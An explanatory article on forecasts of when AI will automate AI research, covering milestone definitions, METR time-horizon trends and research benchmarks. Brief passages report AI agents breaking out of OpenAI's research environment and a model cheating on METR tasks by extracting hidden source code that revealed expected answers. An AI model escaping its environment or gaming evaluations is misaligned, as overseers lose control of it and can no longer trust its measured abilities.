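# Timelines for AI systems assisting or automating AI research and development

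## What exactly is being forecast

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving AI systems by choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments, preparing data, and training and evaluating models. Forecasts of its automation estimate when AI systems will take over this work from people. The date matters because an AI that improves AI could speed up its own improvement, and progress might then become much faster. The idea goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion".

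A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, begins as a large neural network with random internal settings. Thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust those settings until the network predicts text, code and images well. A second stage of training then rewards it for useful answers and finished tasks. Most of the human work happens around those runs. Engineers write the training code and fix it when it breaks, while other staff gather and filter data or build practice tasks. Researchers test possible improvements in small experiments before trying them in a large run, and they evaluate the results to see whether the model got better or only looks better. Someone also has to decide which ideas deserve scarce chips. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI divides this work into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate), using a taxonomy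 from the research group Epoch AI, and warns that trouble in any one part can hold up everything else.

Forecasters use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Two laboratories with the same chips and equally fast programmers can learn at very different rates if one keeps picking better experiments.

They also need a single measure that combines the two things that make models stronger, more computation and better algorithms. This measure, effective compute, is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, assumes that algorithms were becoming five times as efficient per year in early 2026 and that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, so effective compute starts out growing about 13-fold a year. (METR is a non-profit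 that measures what AI systems can do.) Algorithmic efficiency is hard to pin down because it can only be measured by how much less computation a model now needs to reach the same score on some test of capability. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, still uses effective compute but calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

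### Assistance, automation and speed

AI assistance means that people do the work faster with AI, while automation means that AI does the work and people are no longer needed. Work can depend heavily on machines without being automated, as Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, illustrates with farming in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Without tractors and other machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall by 100%, since no combine harvester runs a farm alone. By her test, agriculture has not even begun to run without people.

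People arguing about AI R&D mix up three quantities. The first is model capability, which researchers often express as a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The second is labour uplift, or how many times more work a person or team gets done with AI than without it. The third is the pace of progress, or how much model capability improves per year.

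Suppose a team's share of its company's chips allows ten experiments a month. In January its coding model can handle programming jobs that take a person an hour, and by July it can handle jobs that take a full working day, so its time horizon has risen eightfold. Researchers who used to spend a week coding the month's experiments now finish in a morning. But the chips still run only ten experiments a month, and the researchers choose them no better than before. The team therefore learns as much in July as it did in January, and its models improve at the same rate.

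Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a real and less extreme case. METR had unusual access to the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and partly because one person's gain is not a gain for the whole company. Even careful answers about individual productivity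 would not show how much the company as a whole had gained.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read METR's report as implying that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They stress that this matters much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If chips and judgement limit a company's progress, it needs far more than 1.7 times the labour to move 1.7 times as fast.

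Labour uplift can be calculated from the share of tasks that AI has taken over. If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks almost instantly, people can spend all their time on the remaining 1 − *f*, and the team gets through 1/(1 − *f*) times as much work. Kwa's METR model uses this formula. He guessed that *f* was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33 to 2 times. An *f* of 0.99 gives 100 times, so the last few percentage points of automation raise uplift far more than the first fifty.

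A long time horizon also does not mean that automation is near. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, but it puts the chance of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. Those tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas, while much research is hard to check and needs many. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. If he is right, forecasts based on benchmark task lengths start with too high an estimate of what AI can do in research.

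### The milestones

People use the word "timelines" with different events in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including the arrival of a particular capability, some effect in the physical world, and the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Even within AI R&D, forecasters have proposed several different tests. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) wrote the "superhuman coder" test for *AI 2027* in *Timelines Forecast*. The same group later moved to the Automated Coder, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes in terms of whom a company would rather lay off. The table lists tests roughly from the loosest to the strictest.

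| Milestone | Source | Operational test | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern | OpenAI | With people directing it, the system completes clearly specified pieces of research, some of them as long as several days' work for a skilled person | Setting priorities, judging ideas and results, deciding what to scale up |
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI Futures Project | The leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Choosing research directions, plus any coding that people still do better |
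| Superhuman coder (SC) | Lifland and Jurkovic | On 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer | Coming up with ideas and ranking them |
| 99% automation | METR | AI can do 99% of AI R&D tasks | The last 1% |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Lifland and colleagues | Roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Any subtasks that people still do better |
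| Full automation | Planned Obsolescence | If the leading company fired all its technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% | Setting very broad goals |
| Successor built without people | The Indian Express | An AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention | None |

The last row is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Many writers use the phrase more loosely, for any stage at which AI contributes noticeably to the next model. The table leaves out Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, because that milestone covers far more than AI research. When the AI Futures Project forecasts "AGI", it means TED-AI.

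The two coding milestones differ in their requirements for speed and cost. An AI that matched a company's best engineer at human speed and cost would not qualify as a superhuman coder, and Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler model allowed a median of four extra months for the AI to become faster and cheaper. Neither coding milestone requires research taste, which a Superhuman AI Researcher must have. Lifland and Jurkovic nonetheless guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a frontier company.

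Cotra defines three levels of automation that help compare such tests. A field reaches "adequacy" when AIs alone can make any progress in it, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would hurt the field more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Chess is at supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong computer. In these terms, the Automated Coder is parity for coding alone. The SAR is something like parity for research as a whole, but with a higher bar because it compares AI with the best people in the world. Cotra places her own 25% test somewhat beyond parity and admits that the number is arbitrary.

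Kwa's 99% fits this scheme badly. In his model, no amount of AI work can make up for the tasks that AI cannot do, and the automated share approaches 100% without reaching it, so research would stop if a company fired its staff at 99%. Taken literally, this means a company could have 100 times its current research labour and still fall short of adequacy. The table's order is therefore a rough guide to how capable the AI has to be, and an AI that passes one test may not have passed all the tests above it.

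Cotra argues that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, the choice of test can easily double or triple the median forecast. In 2026 she thought that a company that replaced its researchers with AI agents would probably grind to a halt within weeks, but she expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within one more. Her forecast for when AI will be able to do AI research by itself could therefore be about two, four or five years, depending only on the test. The same three-year gap would make little difference to a forecast of thirty years.

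Another problem is that nobody will run most of these tests. No company will dismiss its engineers to find out whether it can do without them, and Cotra expects AIs to reach adequacy unnoticed because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely do it. Her test also allows for some human involvement. In earlier predictions in Planned Obsolescence, she imagined full automation as human researchers setting goals that would take a team years, then leaving thousands of agents to run the experiments. She gave that a 10% chance by the end of 2026.

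Forecasters need a measurable proxy for the milestone they are predicting, but they disagree about which one to use. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same definition of a superhuman coder, yet Lifland's median guess for the time horizon it required was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and gave most weight to coding uplift instead.

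### How to read a date

A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The event could still come much later. In April 2025, Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. That means a 10% chance by 2026, another 40% between then and 2030, and the remaining 50% spread over the following decades. Such a right-skewed distribution makes sense because the milestone cannot arrive before today, but unknown obstacles could delay it.

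In a distribution skewed toward later years, the most likely year usually comes before the median. This caused much confusion about *AI 2027*. Lifland and Jurkovic had 2027 among the most likely years in all their model-based forecasts, and the scenario used that year, but Lifland's own median was 2030. Small disagreements between forecasters also matter less when their intervals are wide. Jurkovic's overall median was 2028, but his interval ran from 2026 to 2040, so many of the same outcomes would have surprised both men.

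Many of the dates are also conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no catastrophe, no serious supply disruption and no slowdown, whether imposed by a government or chosen by the companies. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had not been clear on this point, and it now forecasts what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by the end of 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that year. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%, so the median moves past 2027 even though the forecaster's view of the technology is the same. Companies do sometimes slow down. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke out of their research environment.

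The dates usually refer to what the leading company has built internally, which may be months ahead of anything the public can use. In November 2026 the central dates ran from 2027 to 2032. Lifland and colleagues all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, while Mowshowitz thought it somewhat less likely than not. The 2032 date was for 99% automation in Kwa's METR model. The uncertainty around these dates was far wider than the range between them.

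## Extrapolating the length of tasks that models can complete

Many forecasts of these milestones extend the trend in METR's chart of time horizons until it reaches tasks of some chosen length, such as a month of work, and use the date when that happens. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the measure because benchmark scores told people little about what a model could do in the real world. The paper measured task length in human working time and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

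### From tasks to a trend line

METR begins with a suite of tasks, currently 228 in about 80 families. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all can be scored automatically.

METR then times skilled people doing the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they are contractors with about five years' experience on average, who get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of a single very slow attempt. If nobody has tried or finished a task, a researcher usually estimates how long it would take. The contractors start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might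 need far less time.

Next, each model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to this:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

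Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly one half. The slope *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For an 80% horizon, the first bracket is 1/4. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. The two horizons would be closer together if the curve were steeper.

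Finally, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. A straight line on that plot means that horizons double at regular intervals, and its slope gives the doubling time.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish these tasks several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies from one 12-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In January, one of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complained that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support.

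### The series and its doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve slightly too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent values by up to 20%. The rows below up to Claude Opus 4.5 show the January values, from before that correction.

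| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
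| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | 16 hours or more | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. On 20 November it published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. His account is second-hand, from The Information.

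The doubling time depends on the year the data start. From 2019 to 2025, it was 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. For models released since 2023, it was 131 days, a little over four months, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days, but that window is short and METR's table has no interval for it.

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the earlier estimates and raising the later one steepened the trend, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131 for largely the same models. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers the new suite better but has no rigid rule for which tasks to include.

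### Extending the line

To complete tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, models would need their time horizon to grow 10.4-fold from 16 hours, which is about 3.4 doublings. This would take 10 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 14 months if it doubles every four months, and 24 months if it doubles every seven months. Counting from spring 2026, when METR measured Claude Mythos Preview, models would reach a one-month horizon in early 2027, summer 2027 or spring 2028, respectively.

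The forecaster may also want a success rate above 50%, or longer tasks. On Naam's reading of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so requiring 80% success adds two doublings. Extending the task length to a working year of about 2,000 hours adds roughly another three and a half doublings at either success rate.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
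|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work, 50% success | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| One month of work, 80% success | 5.4 | 16 months | 22 months | 38 months |
| One year of work, 50% success | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| One year of work, 80% success | 9.0 | 26 months | 36 months | 63 months |

Everyone using this table accepts METR's data and assumes steady doubling, and the answers still run from under a year to more than five.

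Results from 2026 are decent evidence against the slowest rate, a seven-month doubling time, for that year, though they do little to distinguish a doubling time of three months from one of four. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for some acceleration and put her median at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and by early March she considered the forecast much too conservative. If The Information's figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, the year's best model had a horizon of about 40 hours by November.

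### Errors in the horizons themselves

If METR's time horizons are all twice too high, every date in the table moves later by only one doubling time, or three to seven months. Errors that grow with the length of the task are worse because they also distort the slope of the trend.

METR's task suite has little data on the long tasks that forecasters need. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. If a model can do most of them, the suite can't set a clear upper limit on the length of task it can complete, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we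 say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

A few tasks can substantially change a model's measured horizon. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning optimisation problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is good at that type of work.

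The shape of the logistic curve can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks. The curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fit becomes shallower to accommodate them. A shallower curve also falls more slowly at the long end, where few tasks constrain it. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

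The human timings are noisy too. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. In a noisy list, the lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, and a rough correction for this lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. Horizons may also be underestimated, because METR averages only the successful human attempts, and people who gave up might have needed much longer. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

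ErnestScribbler's more useful result is that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks are longer relative to the short ones than they appear, and the doubling time could change too.

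Cheating is harder to correct for. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's standard practice is to count such attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of about 11 hours, with an interval from five to 40. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because this leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The scoring rule alone accounts for the difference between 11 and 270 hours, which is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR considers none of the three values robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was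 not far ahead of its rivals.

### Clean tasks and messy work

Even if METR had hundreds of long tasks and perfect human timings, the time horizon would still describe a particular kind of work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on the original paper's list of differences between METR's tasks and real ones. A computer can score the answers to METR's tasks, which leaves little room for value judgements. The AI does not have to coordinate or compete with anyone else. Resources such as computing time are rarely tight, and in few tasks does a single mistake have severe consequences. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

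That criticism goes too far, since a model that could not write working code for an hour would be of little use in AI research, and models can clearly do that now. But METR accepts much of the criticism. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its cross-domain study found similar exponential growth in other domains but different horizon lengths, which would help a forecaster who needs only the growth rate.

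Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, objects to measuring task length at a 50% success rate. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, he argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability is the main weakness of generative AI and that the chart does not address it. Others worried that the model had become too capable for METR's task suite to measure. Marcus replied that plenty of room for improvement remained at an 80% success rate, and more at 95%.

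METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Because the 50% and 80% trends look similar, METR expects the same trend at higher reliability. This assumes that *β* in the formula stays roughly constant as models improve. The 99% horizon would then be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and would double just as often.

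METR's data give this some support. A version with one slope for all models predicted results on held-out families of tasks better than a version with a separate slope for each model. But individual models can depart from the pattern. In the first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

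Even if the slope is constant, Marcus has a point about the level. The fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. That number is rough because METR's curve fits very short tasks poorly, but getting from 20 seconds to a month takes 15 doublings, compared with about four at 50%. Whether AI research needs anything like 99% reliability depends on how easily people or other programs can catch mistakes. An agent that fails half the time is still valuable if a test exposes the failure in a minute, but much less so if the failure surfaces three weeks into a training run.

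### Horizons on real research tasks

Records from inside the companies can be used to test both objections directly. Naam calculates that AI can complete real research tasks with 80% success if, at OpenAI, they take a person about 16 minutes or, at Google, about nine minutes. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The benchmark horizons he infers from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

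If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would delay every date by about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam thinks the gap is growing. He argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's own success rates suggest more mixed progress. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. METR's formula gives approximate horizons from these rates if each band is represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes.

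Both results can hold because the curve became flatter, as the agents got much better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. One plausible reason is that many failures on short tasks in real work have little to do with length. For example, an agent may lack background that everyone on the team knows, or a tool may break. The type of work also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models.

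The fit is crude because it uses only two bands, and the 80% values lie well outside them. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he adjusted OpenAI's data and this calculation does not. The mix of tasks may also have changed, if researchers gave better agents harder jobs. Still, extending the two trends from October 2026 shows how much the timeline depends on the required success rate. Agents would reach month-long research tasks at 50% success in 2029, and at 80% success around 2041. The second date is not a credible forecast, but it undermines METR's assumption that all success rates improve together, at least for real research, where Marcus's objection is stronger than it is on METR's benchmark.

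### The horizon that would be enough

A forecaster still has to decide which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. For the superhuman coder, a similar milestone, Lifland's horizon is ten years and Jurkovic's is a month and a half. These are about 6.3 doublings apart, so at four months per doubling, the choice between them moves the forecast date by just over two years.

No existing data can settle how long a time horizon the milestone requires, because no model has reached the milestone and nobody can compare such a model's horizon with its effect on a company. The answer also depends on what METR's tasks leave out. If an AI that can do clean month-long tasks can also learn a large company's codebase, cope with vague requests and notice its own mistakes, a month might be plenty. If those skills lag far behind, an AI could finish year-long benchmark tasks and still need engineers.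 METR's November update gives some reason to expect a lag. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

The trend may also change from exponential, where each doubling of the horizon takes the same time, to "superexponential", where each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months and every later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor, the horizon grows from 16 hours to a working year in about 21 months, instead of the 28 months it would take at a constant four months per doubling. Because the doubling times shrink by a fixed ratio, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. An infinite horizon means that task length no longer limits what models can complete. The usual argument for expecting superexponential growth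 is that a two-year project requires few skills that a one-year project does not, so each further doubling may require less new ability than the last.

METR's original paper found that an exponential curve fitted its data much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Those data ended in March 2025. Doubling times have been shorter since then, which could reflect either superexponential growth or a single switch to a faster steady rate around 2024. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is longer than the earlier estimate of 89 days and so isn't evidence that doubling times are still shrinking. However, METR had changed its tasks again by then, which makes the two estimates harder to compare.

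The choice of curve affects how much the required horizon matters. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches Jurkovic's month and a half after 16 months and Lifland's ten years after 41. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the waits are 14 and 27 months. Forecasters who put horizons into their simulations therefore have to guess both the required length and the curve, and a wrong guess about the length shifts the forecast date much less if the curve is superexponential.

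## Testing models on AI research tasks

A time horizon combines results from many kinds of task into one number. Researchers can test more directly whether AI could take over AI research by giving a model a piece of that research and comparing its work with a person's. Deciding what counts as good work is difficult. In the simplest tests, a computer measures the outcome, such as how fast a program runs. In the most realistic tests, the model must produce a finding, and experienced researchers judge its value.

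### Engineering problems with a fixed goal

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024. It has seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as speeding up a program that runs on a graphics chip, or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger model. Each problem comes with working but mediocre code. METR scaled the scores so that this code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1, though scores above 1 are possible. For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

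With two hours per problem, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, so they found the easy improvements quickly. They then gained little from extra time, while people kept learning from what they had already tried.

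PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests models on a longer task. A model gets one of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and has to reproduce its results without the original code. OpenAI and the researchers who wrote the papers broke them down into 8,316 small requirements. Another language model checks each requirement, and the score is the weighted share that the attempt meets. The best agent at launch scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with machine-learning PhDs reached 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. As in RE-Bench, the model led at first and the humans later overtook it, but here its lead lasted longer, for roughly the first day.

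Both results come from older models. METR added the RE-Bench problems to the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, which suggests that the experts no longer lead at eight hours, although time horizons don't directly compare models with experts.

OpenAI has replaced some of its older tests too, and gives its reasons in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Models were getting close to the top score on one internal test, and another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. Unsolvable problems can mislead forecasters for years, because the missing points look like tasks that models cannot yet do. OpenAI's new suite of five tests does not include PaperBench.

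### Speeding up training code

Anthropic has given successive models the same task, which is to make code that trains a small language model run as fast as possible. The score is the speedup over the starting code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

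The model's speedup is 13 times the person's, but that does not make the model 13 times as good an engineer, because speedups multiply. If each useful change makes the code 2.2 times as fast, two changes give a speedup of 4.8 and five give about 52, so a model that finds five improvements where a person finds two will appear more than ten times better. The person also spent at most one working day on the task, and an expert with a month might achieve far more than a fourfold speedup.

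OpenAI has a similar test, NanoGPT, but scores it in a way that makes the same kind of progress look small. An agent gets one H100, a powerful AI chip, and has to train a small language model to a set standard in as little time as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that the agent saves:

score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

A speedup of *s* therefore scores 1 − 1/*s*. The best human solution scores 72.38%, a speedup of about 3.6. This is not comparable with Anthropic's 52-fold speedup because the two companies start from different code, but the choice of scale can greatly change how progress looks. On OpenAI's scale, Anthropic's year of progress from a threefold to a 52-fold speedup would be a rise from 67% to 98%. A forecaster who saw only those percentages might conclude that progress was slowing as it approached the maximum.

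OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on NanoGPT. It adds that success on such a small training setup does not show that a model could design and operate a full-scale training run.

### Open-ended research

In all these tests, people had already chosen the question. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, left more of that choice to its AI Scientist-v2 system, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote up the results. In 2025 Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One got reviews good enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned.

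*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls Sakana's workshop result an "early proof of concept", which seems about right. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, and Sakana's staff chose which three papers to send. They also judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers from NeurIPS, another leading conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not simply recall the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers behind the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

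Two cases cannot establish a success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of satisfying the judges would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The judges also knew their own findings, which may have made them harsh towards a different but reasonable approach. Human researchers have plenty of work rejected too. The way the agents failed is still informative, because engineering problems were not the cause.

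A month later, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported a very different result. Their automated researchers mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they worked on, where an alignment failure is a way that a model behaves against its developers' intentions.

The difference is that the agents had a score to improve for each alignment failure. Suppose a model too often agrees with users who are wrong. Someone can write 500 questions containing mistakes and count how often the model agrees. An agent can then change the training data, run the questions again, and keep the change only if the count falls. After repeating this hundreds of times, it may have a good fix without understanding why the fix works.

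The NeurIPS questions had no such number. An agent had to decide which experiments would be informative, whether a surprising result was a discovery or a bug, and which facts about the data were worth reporting. If it chose an uninteresting direction on the first day, the code would still run and the charts would still look fine, so neither would reveal the mistake.

The samples are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the contrast. If all 12 tasks had been equally hard and two had failed, the probability of both failures being on the open-ended questions would have been 1 in 66. However, the studies applied different standards, and reducing a failure is an easier goal than satisfying an expert.

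How soon AI research is automated therefore depends partly on how much of it has a score to improve. Chan and colleagues argue that AI R&D may be automated before most other work, partly because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. An agent can make a change, observe the effect and move on, which is much harder in biology. Much of the everyday work at a frontier company fits this description, including cutting the cost of a training run or raising a model's success rate on a set of practice tasks.

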